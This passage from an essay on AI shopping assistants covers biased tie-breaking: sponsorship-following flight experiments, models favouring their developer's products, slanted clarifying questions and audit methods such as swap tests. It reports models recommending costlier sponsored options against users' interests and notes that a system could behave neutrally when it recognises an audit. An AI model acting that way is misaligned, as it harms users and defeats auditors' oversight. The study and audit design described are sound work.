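The experiment shows how far models will go to follow a commercial suggestion when the sponsored flight costs twice as much as another on a similar schedule. It doesn't show how they behave when the options are equal. A model that followed the suggestion at double the price would very likely also follow it if the prices were the same. But a low score in the table doesn't predict neutrality, because a model might reject the sponsored flight only for its price, and choose it every time when it costs the user nothing extra.

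Favouring the deployer in ties and protecting the user otherwise might look like the sensible way to follow both parties' wishes. Nobody appears to have run the flight experiment with equal prices, which would be an easy way to test whether models do this.

The instruction seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%, most models did not respond to it consistently. Telling a model whose side to take did not always work either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests.

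Without such an instruction, a visible sponsorship can count against a product. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a "sponsored" tag lowered a product's odds of selection by about a fifth, while an "overall pick" badge multiplied them by almost nine. A marketplace that gave its own product such a badge could therefore influence shopping agents much more than a properly labeled advertiser.

#### Asking for a table

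*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. When the researchers added a sentence to the user's message asking for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

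This is probably because a table puts the two prices next to each other, which makes it hard to justify recommending the one that costs double. A table wouldn't help if the earbuds cost the same at both shops, because the two rows would be identical and the model would still have to choose one.

Maier and colleagues also found that small mistakes in running such an experiment could greatly change the results. In their first version, the model that classified the answers often reached its length limit before giving a verdict. The software counted those answers as unclear, and the measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

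#### Influence through the question

A deployer can also influence a choice before the model compares the options. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model generated a question for a simulated shopper, and another used the shopper's answer to recommend one of two products. The second model had no information about which product had a sponsor.

In one example, two pairs of headphones had equally good battery life, but pair B was far more comfortable and pair A was far better on another feature. Suppose B is the sponsored pair and the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the feature on which A is better may still truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends B. It has followed the answer correctly, but A would have suited the shopper better.

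Li compared three instructions for the model that asked the question. With a neutral instruction, 40% of the 40 shoppers ended up with the sponsored product. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from one product, but that it should stay helpful, changed nothing. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. As a result, 12 of the 40 shoppers got a worse product, and none got a better one.

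The products and shoppers were artificial, and the cases all followed the same simple pattern, so 70% isn't an estimate for real shops. But the experiment identifies a problem with asking users to settle hard comparisons, such as the one between the cabin by the lake and the flat in Rome. The question asked can determine which option the user picks, and nothing unusual would appear in a log of the final comparison.

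#### An interest nobody mentions

A model may also respond to an interest it wasn't told to serve. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told eight models to be objective and asked them whether an invented company should cut an investment to raise its short-term income. The documents showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if income reached a target. When income was about to fall just short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an average of 8.1 percentage points more of the budget. The increase was 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor.

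The difference of 3.8 points is small, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. A follow-up adds some support, since the shift was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. A shopping model that could read its deployer's commission rates might similarly favor products with higher commissions, although the weak response to commissions in the flight experiment suggests that not every model would.

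### Favouring the company that made the model

Models often favour their own developer's AI products, but they don't consistently favour its other products. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

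*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) tried to allow for real differences in quality by comparing models' rankings of AI products for various tasks with the products' performance on standard tests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed their own company's products an average of 0.2 positions higher than the test results justified, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's models. A difference this small would rarely move a product past a clearly better one, but it could settle many near-ties. Part of the gap might reflect qualities that users care about but the tests missed.

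Pinkowish avoided this problem by making the options identical. In the basic version of the supplier test, the proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai differed only in the name at the top. Both OpenAI models in the test strongly favoured OpenAI, even though the prompt didn't tell them which company had made them.

In another version, Pinkowish told each model that one of the four suppliers had created it. The claim was usually false, but it changed which supplier the models recommended. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. When researchers convinced one model that it was another, its preference followed the identity they had given it, not its real one.

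System prompts usually include the name of the company that made the assistant, so that the assistant can answer users who ask. A company could include its name for this reason alone and still gain an advantage when options are tied. If a travel site rents the same model and gives it a different name, the model might break ties differently.

#### Advice about investments, jobs and other models

Betley and colleagues looked for the same bias in less obvious cases. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and its answers mostly didn't mention that the name had affected them. This result is hard to interpret because the difference in forecasts might reflect an assessment that one company would survive a crash better than the other.

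The result of a second test is harder to explain that way. The user showed the model a post that criticised language models and mentioned one AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would use language models to build AI with human-level general abilities. The company in the post shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude models again leaned towards Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias in either test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

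The test closest to a tie used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to grade written answers. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them as the work of different models. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude 3 Opus than to those labelled GPT-4o. Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

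Many of these effects were small. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results can't show whether Claude is more biased than its competitors.

#### Cloud services in code

*The Invisible Hand* analysed more than 20,000 pieces of code from seven models. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a single provider gets everything. The index averaged 0.91 for speech recognition, where over 78.7% of the code used Google's services.

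Only two of the seven models preferred Google to Amazon more strongly overall, Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta doesn't profit from Google's cloud, so a preference that both models share could reflect the code that programmers have published rather than self-promotion. Catal and colleagues' comparison with unaffiliated models avoids this confusion.

Models can also favour one country's companies. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, in *Are They Playing Favourites?*, asked three models 4,140 questions about topics such as airlines, laptops and universities. The American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, showed a marked preference for American names, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was more balanced. A habit learned from English-language text would explain the American models' preference at least as well as a plan to help American firms.

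### Instruction, training data or deliberate training

A model's preference for a company can come from an instruction in the prompt, from patterns in the training data that nobody put there for commercial reasons, or from training that someone designed to create it. Any of the three can produce the same choices, and each experimental design can rule out only some of them.

| Design | Example | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
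|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the instruction | Li's three instructions | The effect of the instruction | Whether any real deployer uses one |
| Change only the identity in the prompt | Pinkowish's stated creators | The effect of telling a model who made it | Why the model links that name to its choice |
| Change only the names on identical options | *Incumbent Advantage* | A preference for a name | Where the preference came from |
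| Compare a company's models with those of other companies | Catal and colleagues' cloud services | A preference beyond general popularity | Whether the company intended it |
| Compare the same model after each stage of training | Parikh's open models | The stage at which a preference appears | Whether anyone intended it |

Instructions are the easiest cause to test because a researcher can add or remove one and keep everything else the same. If a preference disappears when the instruction is removed, the instruction caused it. But outsiders usually can't see or change a commercial assistant's system prompt. If the developer sells access to the underlying model, they can test it without that prompt. A difference between the model's choices and the assistant's would suggest that the prompt or other software plays a part.

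Training is harder to study because an outsider usually sees only the finished model. Parikh used three openly published models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage teaches a model to continue text from the web and other sources, and the second teaches it to answer requests. In the third, *preference optimisation*, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to produce the kind that a judge, often another language model, marked as better.

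The models' choices between brands had hardly changed after the second stage. Preference optimisation then raised the probability of choosing the shared favourite (Brooks over Nike, for example) by 11 to 24 percentage points. Parikh searched the training data for an explanation and found almost none. In the 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one model family, the better answer to a request for advice named the eventual favourite three times, and the worse answer named it once.

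The effect also appeared with unbranded products. When asked to choose a sauce, one of the models picked pesto 5% of the time after the first stage and 67% of the time after preference optimisation. The model seems to have learned a general idea of what a good answer looks like and applied it to questions that the training data barely covered.

Some of that idea may come from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated the answers used to train one of the models, Tulu 3. Where Tulu 3 and GPT-4o had started with different preferred brands, preference optimisation moved Tulu 3's choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14. This is approximate because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that did the rating. If the result is right, one company's model can pass on its preferences to another company's model without either company arranging it.

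None of these designs can show whether a preference was trained deliberately. Suppose a company's models choose its own cloud service 30 percentage points more often than other models do. The company may have trained them on its own manuals to help them write better code for its customers. It may have used its own programmers as judges, who preferred the tools they knew. Or it may have rewarded the models for choosing its service. Song and colleagues showed that training can create a preference for a particular source, so the last explanation is possible, but the models' choices alone can't confirm it.

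Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, for example from the training data, the instructions given to the judges, or messages about why someone chose them. A developer could also retrain a model without the suspect data and see whether the preference disappeared. Preferences that point in different directions are weak evidence against a plan. If Google had set out to train its models to promote its products, it would be odd for them to recommend Chrome less often than other companies' models do.

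### Why an unplanned preference can pay as well as a planned one

In the earbuds example, if the model picks Shop A in 70% of the 300,000 ties and near-ties, the deployer earns €300,000 more than under an even split, and Shop B makes 60,000 fewer sales. These amounts are the same whether the deployer instructed the model to prefer Shop A, trained it to do so, or happened to use a model that had read more about Shop A.

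A company can even gain from a preference in a model it has no influence over. When Meta's Llama writes code that uses Google's speech recognition service, Google may get a paying customer.

An unplanned preference can also be easier for a company to keep than a planned one, because there is no instruction for an employee to leak or contract for a regulator to find. EU rules on paid rankings apply when someone pays for a higher position, so they may not cover a preference that nobody paid for. The company can also truthfully say it never told the model to favour anyone.

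That defence weakens once the company knows about the preference. Suppose a deployer tests two versions of a model that serve users equally well. One picks Shop A in half of ties and the other in 70%. If the deployer releases the second version because it earns an extra €300,000 in commission from Shop A, the commission has determined how the model breaks ties, even though nobody designed the habit. The deployer would have released the first version if Shop B had been paying instead.

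The same can happen without anyone comparing shops. A team might test many small changes to an assistant and keep those that raise both user satisfaction and revenue. When two shops' offers are equally good, satisfaction barely depends on which shop gets the order, so the team ends up selecting changes by their effect on revenue. After enough rounds, the assistant could favour Shop A almost as reliably as if someone had instructed it to, and everyone involved could honestly say they had only kept the version that performed best.

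## How an outsider can detect a biased tie-break

Seeing an assistant settle one tie in favour of Shop A tells an outsider almost nothing about its tie-break rule, because an assistant choosing between two shops at random would also pick Shop A half the time. Ten purchases help only a little, since random choice would still give Shop A seven or more of the ten orders about 17% of the time. An auditor can detect a bias only from a pattern across many choices, and so first needs to know how many to collect.

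### How many choices an audit needs

An auditor who compares Shop A's share of tied orders with 50% can make two mistakes: accusing a fair assistant of bias, or missing a bias that exists. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of accusing a fair assistant, counting bias in either direction. They then collect enough data to have an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of a given size. If Shop A's true share is p, the number of tied choices they need is approximately

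n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For a true share of 60%, the top of the fraction is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, so n is about 194.

| Shop A's true share of ties | Tied choices needed | Queries needed if 30% produce ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 160 |
| 60% | 194 | 650 |
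| 55% | 783 | 2,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 16,300 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of choices needed to detect a bias, whatever the size of the deployer's business. A larger business does earn more from the same bias. In the earbuds example, a 52% share would earn the deployer an extra €30,000 in commission on a million orders and €30 million on a billion, and an auditor would need 16,300 queries in either case.

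The formula assumes that every choice adds new information. If an auditor asks about 100 products ten times each, the ten answers about one product will tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide only as much information as about 182 independent ones, which is slightly too few to detect even a 60% share. An auditor therefore learns more by asking about more products than by repeating the same question.

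### Regression: comparing position with quality

Outsiders often can't set up ties of their own and have to study choices a company has already made, between offers that differ in many ways. One approach is a regression, which estimates how much each feature of an offer contributes to its position:

1. Collect lists of results and record each offer's position, supplier, price, rating, delivery time and other visible qualities.
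2. Fit a formula that predicts position from those qualities, with an extra term for offers from the favoured supplier.
3. Use the size of the extra term as the estimate of bias.

In its simplest form, the formula is

position = a + b × price + c × rating + … + ψ × favoured

where "favoured" is 1 for the favoured supplier's offers and 0 for all others. If ψ is −4, those offers appear four places nearer the top than others with the same recorded qualities.

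An auditor can't record everything, which limits this method. If Shop A handles complaints better and the data don't cover complaints, a ranking based on good service will look biased towards Shop A.

In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) tested this with simulated markets in which they knew the true bias. Sales depended partly on a quality that the platform could see and the researcher couldn't. The regression correctly identified whether there was bias, and in which direction, in 78% of all simulations, but in only 13% of those without bias. The 13% is low mostly because the simulations were set up so that hidden quality was related to ownership in six of the seven no-bias scenarios. In a real market, nobody outside the company knows how strong that relationship is. In one pair of simulations, the platform's products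 had an average position of 14th both times, once because of a strong bias and once because of better hidden quality.

Recording more qualities can also hide bias. If the auditor includes a proxy criterion, such as whether a seller uses Amazon's delivery service, the formula will count any favouritism that works through delivery as an effect of the delivery service. The estimated effect of Amazon's name could then be zero even though the ranking favours sellers that pay Amazon for delivery.

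### Outcome tests: comparing results at the same position

An outcome test checks whether the favoured supplier's products sell worse than others ranked in the same position, allowing for price, so the auditor does not have to record every quality of each product. For example, if a platform ranks products only by how well it expects them to sell, its own products in fifth place should sell about as well as other products in fifth place. If they sell less, the platform has probably placed them too high.

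In the same simulations, this test was right 98% of the time and missed only small biases. But the auditor needs sales figures, which platforms rarely share. The test also assumes that moving up one place increases sales by the same proportion for every supplier.

Reimers and Waldfogel base the test on a definition of bias. They consider two totals: consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond what they pay, and seller surplus, which is the sellers' combined profit. A ranking is on the *frontier* if no other ranking could raise one total without lowering the other. A platform may favour buyers or sellers and still be on the frontier. It is biased if it favours some products in a way that takes the outcome below the frontier. In their model, the platform ranks products by a score:

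score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal to buyers + ψ × favoured

The weights κ₁ and κ₂ determine how the platform balances sellers' revenue against buyers' interests, and ψ is the bias.

This definition doesn't cover exact ties. If two offers have the same price and appeal, swapping their positions changes neither total, because one seller gains what the other loses. A platform that always lists its own offer first in an exact tie therefore stays on the frontier. It would also pass the outcome test, since its own offers sell as well as any others would in the same place. In near-ties, the favoured offers would do slightly worse, but by no more than the tolerance, so an auditor would need a lot of data to notice.

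Outcome tests can also go wrong when some offers win easily and others barely win. Suppose a platform is neutral, but Shop A's offers win first place by a wide margin and Shop B's win it narrowly. Shop A's offers will sell better in first place than Shop B's, and the test will wrongly indicate bias against Shop A.

#### When the two tests disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel applied both tests to three sets of real rankings. Amazon publishes some of the e-books on its Kindle Daily Deal page, so it may have a reason to promote them. Expedia doesn't own hotels, so the researchers checked whether it ranked chain hotels differently. On Spotify, they compared songs from major record labels, which own stakes in the company, with songs from independent labels.

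| Products tested | Regression | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own e-books | 5 positions too high | 43 positions too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | About 0.6 positions too low | About 2 positions too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify | 1.2 positions too high | 4.2 positions too low |

For Spotify, the tests point in opposite directions. Major-label songs ranked higher than their recorded features would predict, which suggests a bias toward them. But listeners also played them 44% more than other songs in the same position, which suggests a bias against them. The songs apparently had an appeal that the recorded features didn't capture.

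The Kindle result is less certain than it looks. Reimers and Waldfogel inferred sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks, and it isn't clear whether those figures separate purchases from loans through Amazon's subscription service, which includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles. In a fuller model of the same data, the bias was about 24 positions. They estimated that the bias reduced consumer surplus by 3.3% and revenue by 5.3%, but described their results as more illustrative of the method than informative about actual bias.

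### Swap tests: exchanging the names

A *swap test* can detect favouritism in an exact tie because the auditor creates the tie:

1. Write two offers with the same product, price, delivery time and reviews.
2. Put Shop A's name on one and Shop B's on the other.
3. Exchange the names and repeat.
4. Randomise which offer comes first in the list.
5. Count how often the assistant picks each name.

The random order matters because many models also favour a position. Suppose an assistant picks Shop A in 90% of trials when it comes first and in 50% when it comes second. An auditor who always put Shop A first would report a share of 90%. Averaged over both orders, Shop A's share is 70%, so its name adds 20 percentage points to an even split, and coming first adds another 20.

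An auditor can extend the test to near-ties by making Shop B cheaper in small steps until the assistant switches. The experiments with skincare brands used this method to estimate how much cheaper an unknown brand had to be to be chosen half the time.

The main difficulty is controlling the assistant's inputs. An auditor can't swap the names on two real shops' websites, and live prices may change between trials. Testing the underlying model with invented pages solves this, but it leaves out the deployer's system prompt, its sorting software and any information about commissions. The model could pass even if the finished assistant favours shops that pay commission.

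A shop's name, like a news outlet's, can carry information that matters to the user. Auditors can reduce this effect by stating the same return policy and guarantee in both offers, although a model might still reasonably favour the shop with the better reputation for honouring them.

The ideal swap would keep the shops' names the same and change which shop pays the commission. Normally only the deployer can do this, but an outsider can compare the AI's choices before and after a shop starts paying or a regulator intervenes.

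### Why studies of Amazon disagree

Researchers have used versions of these methods to look for *self-preferencing* on Amazon, meaning that the company treats its own products more favourably than similar ones from others. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note that outsiders can easily observe how participants behave in digital markets, unlike in traditional ones, and discuss how regulators could use algorithmic audits. But studies using data that anyone can see on Amazon's pages have reached very different results from one another.

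*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) examines 3,019 searches by 184 US shoppers who had installed a browser extension. With price, ratings, delivery and the match between product title and search held constant, Amazon's own brands appeared 3.8 positions nearer the top than other products, and sponsored products appeared 6.6 positions nearer. Across several versions of the analysis, the advantage for Amazon's brands was 30% to 60% as large as the advantage for sponsored products. The paper acknowledges that click and purchase rates, which the researchers couldn't see, might justify the higher positions.

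Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no self-preferencing by Amazon in Germany, France and the UK. They measured each product's share of visibility across about a million search terms a day, giving more weight to popular searches and high positions. Their first study followed 2,276 products that Amazon and other companies sold at different times. This is close to a natural swap test, because only the seller in the Buy Box changes while the product stays the same. Products were significantly more visible when Amazon was the seller in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, where the difference was 4.9%. Even if there were no effect anywhere, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

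The second study compared Amazon Basics products with those of similar brands from other companies. Amazon's products were 46% to 50% less visible than their recorded qualities would predict.

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, reported the largest advantage. In 8.2 million search listings on Amazon's sites for 22 countries, Amazon's brands ranked 24 positions higher than other products similar in price, rating and a few other features.

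#### Different comparisons

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things. Jürgensmeier and Skiera's first study concerns who sells a product, while the other comparisons concern whose brand is on it. The first study takes the Buy Box winner as given and measures whether the product then becomes easier to find, so even it doesn't test how Amazon chooses between sellers with equal offers. Amazon held the Buy Box in 70% of the observations of bestsellers, but the study can't show whether it won too often.

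The two studies also measured positions in lists of different lengths. Farronato and colleagues' searches returned 76 results on average, so an advantage of 3.8 positions is about 5% of the list. Waldfogel kept about 150 results per search, so an advantage of 24 positions is about 16%. Waldfogel's figure is about six times as large in raw positions, but about three times as large as a share of the list.

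#### Different adjustments for quality

The choice of recorded qualities probably explains much of the rest. Waldfogel adjusted for only a few, so his estimate of favouritism could include more of the products' real appeal. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also adjusted for past sales, which depend on both buyers' preferences and past prominence. If Amazon had promoted its own products for years, they would have more sales and reviews as a result, and adjusting for these would hide some of the earlier favouritism.

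This could matter a lot in the Amazon Basics comparison. Before adjustment, those products were only 9.6% less visible than their rivals. The adjusted estimate is much larger because they also sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the formula predicted they would be more visible. When Jürgensmeier and Skiera used an outcome test instead, they found no significant difference in two of the three countries and a disadvantage for Amazon Basics in the third. The direction of their conclusion therefore seems more reliable than the size of the disadvantage they estimated.

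Jürgensmeier and Skiera counted only unpaid results, but in sponsored results, Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as comparable products. Amazon could promote its brand through advertising without changing the unpaid ranking.

#### Different kinds of uncertainty

A real difference may exist even when a test finds no significant one. Jürgensmeier and Skiera estimated a 1.6% advantage for Amazon across the three countries' bestsellers combined, with a 95% range from about −4% to +8%. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. For batteries, the range runs from about −11% to +73%, so that sample provides very little evidence either way.

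#### What changed after regulators acted

Waldfogel calls the 24-position gap a "rank differential" because shoppers might prefer Amazon's brands. The change over time is better evidence of bias. The EU designated Amazon as a gatekeeper on 6 September 2023, and the FTC sued it later that month. At the end of October, the advantage of Amazon's brands suddenly fell from about 30 positions to about 20, while the rank differentials of other common brands stayed roughly constant.

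A brand's appeal is unlikely to change that much within a few weeks, so Amazon almost certainly began to treat its own brands differently. A later version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (Waldfogel, 2024), found that about three quarters of the fall came from changes in which Amazon products appeared in the results at all. An audit that followed only products still in the results would have missed most of the fall.

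The fall occurred in the EU, the US and elsewhere, so it can't be attributed to one regulator. It also doesn't prove that the earlier ranking was biased, because Amazon could have ranked its brands fairly before and too low afterwards. But Amazon told the EU in March 2024 that its rankings were unbiased. If that was true, the earlier rankings had favoured Amazon.

#### Estimating the hidden appeal

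*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) uses its experiment with hidden products to account for unobserved quality. Hiding products moved the others up the page for reasons unrelated to their quality, which let the researchers separate the effect of position from a product's appeal. Amazon's brands ranked about four positions higher than similar products when the researchers adjusted only for visible features, and about two positions higher when they also adjusted for estimated unobserved appeal.

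Roughly half of the apparent favouritism in this sample may therefore reflect what shoppers wanted. The remaining two positions didn't harm shoppers on average. The researchers estimated that moving Amazon's brands down would slightly reduce consumer surplus, because some shoppers strongly prefer those brands. One of the three researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after they completed the work.

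Together, the studies make it likely that Amazon gave its own brands some extra prominence in 2022 and 2023, and that shoppers' preferences justified part of it. None shows how Amazon treats two sellers with the same offer.

| Study | Comparison | Place and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farronato and colleagues, 2023 | Amazon's brands and others | US, 2022 | 3.8 positions higher |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, first study | Same product, different seller | Germany, France, UK, 2020–21 | No clear difference in seven of eight samples |
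| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, second study | Amazon Basics and similar brands | Germany, France, UK, 2020–21 | 46% to 50% less visible |
| Waldfogel | Amazon's brands and others | 22 countries, 2023–24 | 24 positions higher, falling from 30 to 20 |
| Farronato and colleagues, 2025 | Amazon's brands and others | US, 2023 | 4 positions higher, or 2 after allowing for hidden appeal |

### A fairness measure that covers exact ties

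Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* defines bias in a way that works better for ties. It interprets the Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing as a fairness rule and borrows from research on when algorithms may take sensitive facts about people into account. Here the sensitive fact is whether an offer belongs to the platform or an affiliated company.

In his definition, the platform predicts how well each offer would do in each position, for example how likely a user would be to buy it. The predictions have to be *calibrated*, so that offers with a predicted chance of 10% really do sell 10% of the time when the platform puts them there. The platform may use ownership to make these predictions, since buyers might prefer its products. But ownership must not affect the ranking in any other way:

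P(position | own offer, predictions, rivals) = P(position | other offer, predictions, rivals)

The difference between the two sides is a natural measure of bias. Suppose two offers each have a predicted chance of 10%. If the platform's own offer gets first place in 80% of such cases, and another company's offer would get it in 50% under the same conditions, the bias is 30 percentage points. By this measure, a fair coin is unbiased, but a rule that always puts the platform's offer first is biased. Reimers and Waldfogel's definition would count both rules as unbiased.

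To deal with proxies, Haupt also has the platform measure how closely each ranking factor is related to ownership and publish a limit. A factor above the limit can affect the predictions but can't earn an offer extra points directly. Amazon's delivery service could then help a seller only as far as it makes buyers more likely to buy.

Haupt prefers that a platform put offers in random order for a small share of its traffic, such as 0.01%, so that predictions are reliable. That share would be too small for a small deployer, because only 100 of a million orders would be randomized, and about 30 of those would be ties in the earbuds example. An outsider also can't check the predictions without the company's records.

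Haupt says the definition applies directly to AI agents, where bias could affect which shops an agent considers, which pages it opens and what it buys. An agent that is biased at any one of these stages fails. But clicks and purchases are poor measures of success when the agent makes the purchase, since it would be producing the evidence for its own predictions. Returns, complaints or later ratings would be better, though users will seldom return earbuds over a 50-cent difference in price.

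### Why audits should concentrate on near-ties

An average over all queries can hide a bias that affects only ties. Suppose 30% of queries are ties, and Shop A wins 55% of them. If it wins 48% of the other queries on merit, its overall share is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 48% = 50.1%, so an auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong.

Differences in quality can hide the bias in the same way. In the experiments with skincare products, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings overall but decided every valid trial when the products were identical.

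A targeted audit can also need far fewer queries. Suppose Shop A's price is equally likely to be anything from €10 below Shop B's to €10 above it, and the assistant buys from Shop A unless its price is more than 50 cents higher. The favouritism affects only 2.5% of queries and raises Shop A's share of purchases from 50% to 52.5%. An auditor who sampled prices from the whole range would need about 3,100 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

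If the auditor instead made Shop A 25 cents more expensive every time, Shop A would win every order. Ten wins in a row would be strong evidence against a coin toss, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. A rule that always bought from the cheaper shop would never produce them. The auditor could then find the tolerance by increasing the price gap until Shop A stopped winning.

It is best to test cases where Shop A is slightly cheaper as well as cases where it is slightly more expensive. An assistant that treats a 25-cent difference as a tie whichever shop is cheaper, and then picks at random, favours neither shop. But if it ignores the difference only when Shop A is more expensive, it favours Shop A even if it then picks at random.

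An auditor can apply the same idea to real choices by looking for pairs of nearly equal offers. Using these pairs also reduces the problem that outcome tests have when some offers win easily. But choosing the pairs requires a measure of quality, and a poor measure will include pairs that users wouldn't consider close. Auditors should decide how to measure quality and how close two offers must be before they look at the results. Otherwise, they could keep changing the definitions until a bias appeared.

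### What an audit can miss

#### Personalisation

A system may treat test accounts differently from real users. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used anonymous searches, which let them collect far more data but might miss favouritism aimed at people with a purchase history. Farronato and colleagues recorded real shoppers' results but could study only volunteers who shopped on a computer and used Amazon often. In their 2025 study, they found no evidence that Amazon personalised search results by demographic group.

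An assistant may know much more about its users than a search engine does. If it favours Shop A only for people who never compare prices, an audit that mixes all users will underestimate the bias, and one that uses new accounts might miss it completely. Auditors can test different user histories separately, but each group needs its own full sample. If 30% of queries produced ties, detecting that Shop A wins 55% of them in each of ten groups would take about 26,000 queries in total.

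#### Changing models

A long audit may measure several versions of the same assistant. At 100 queries a day, collecting 2,600 takes almost four weeks, and the deployer could update the model or change a commission in that time. Waldfogel's overall average of 24 positions, for example, combines an advantage of about 30 in the first months with one of about 20 later. Running all the queries within a day or two gives a clearer result for one version, and repeating the audit shows whether that result still holds.

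#### Systems that recognise a test

Swap tests can be easy to spot because few users ask the same question hundreds of times or compare two shops with identical descriptions. A deployer could use such signs to send suspected tests to a neutral version of its assistant. A model could also behave more carefully when its input looks artificial, even if nobody designed it to.

Auditors can make their tests harder for a deployer to detect by varying the wording, spreading queries across accounts and mixing them with ordinary requests. Recording real users' results, with their consent, is even harder to distinguish from normal use, but the auditor then can't control the offers and has to wait for near-ties to occur.

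#### Patterns without intent

Even a clear pattern doesn't prove intent, since an unplanned habit can produce the same choices as an instruction. A larger sample makes it more certain that the pattern is real but doesn't reveal its cause.

The timing of a change can narrow the possible causes. If Shop A's share rises from 50% to 70% in the week it starts paying commission, and the shares of similar shops that don't pay stay the same relative to each other, the payment is a likely cause. But Shop A may also have connected its stock system to the assistant that week, making its orders more reliable. If its share falls back when the payments stop but the connection stays in place, the commission is a much better explanation. The auditor still wouldn't know whether anyone had planned the effect.

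## What a tie-break policy could say, and how to check that it is followed

An auditor who sees only an assistant's choices has to infer its tie-break rule from a pattern. If the deployer states the rule in advance and keeps the records needed to check it, the auditor can check individual choices against the rule, and even one unexplained breach is evidence.

### Six rules for the same order

Suppose again that Shop A and Shop B are tied or nearly tied in 300,000 of a million earbuds orders, and that only Shop A pays the deployer a €5 commission.

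#### Asking the user or showing every option

The assistant can ask which shop to use. This protects preferences it doesn't know about, such as using a loyalty card at Shop B, but it takes up the user's time. Someone with 60 ties a year would get more than one question a week, mostly about shops they don't care about. If the offers differ only by a few cents, the assistant could just buy the cheaper one without asking. Asking makes more sense when the options differ in kind, like the cabin and the flat, or when a single question can establish a standing preference, such as "use shops where I already have an account". A deployer can game this rule by slanting the wording of the question or making "Buy from Shop A" the largest button.

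Showing every tied option also leaves the choice to the user, who can then check whether the offers are equal. This is easy with two shops, but with twelve, the screen may have room for only three, and the assistant needs another tie-break rule to pick those. The order of the list also affects what users choose, so a deployer could favor Shop A by always listing it first and still truthfully say that it shows everything. This policy doesn't work for an agent that buys without approval, because the user doesn't see the options before the purchase.

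#### Drawing at random or taking turns

A random draw gives each shop about half of the tied orders, whatever either of them pays. In near-ties, users pay more half the time because the draw picks the more expensive shop. The deployer also loses most of its reason to widen the tolerance, unless Shop A is usually more expensive. In that case, a wider tolerance gives Shop A an even chance at orders it would have lost. A dishonest deployer could also repeat the draw until it picked Shop A.

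Rotation alternates orders between the shops. After 1,000 ties each has exactly 500, while a random draw would leave Shop A with anything from about 469 to 531 in 95% of cases. But rotation is predictable, so a shop that knows its turn is next can raise its price to the edge of the tolerance for that one order. If a single queue covers all products, someone at Shop A could also order a €3 cable when it is Shop B's turn, so that Shop A gets the next order, for a laptop. Separate queues for each product and price range would prevent this but require more bookkeeping.

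#### Using a fixed criterion or declaring a favourite

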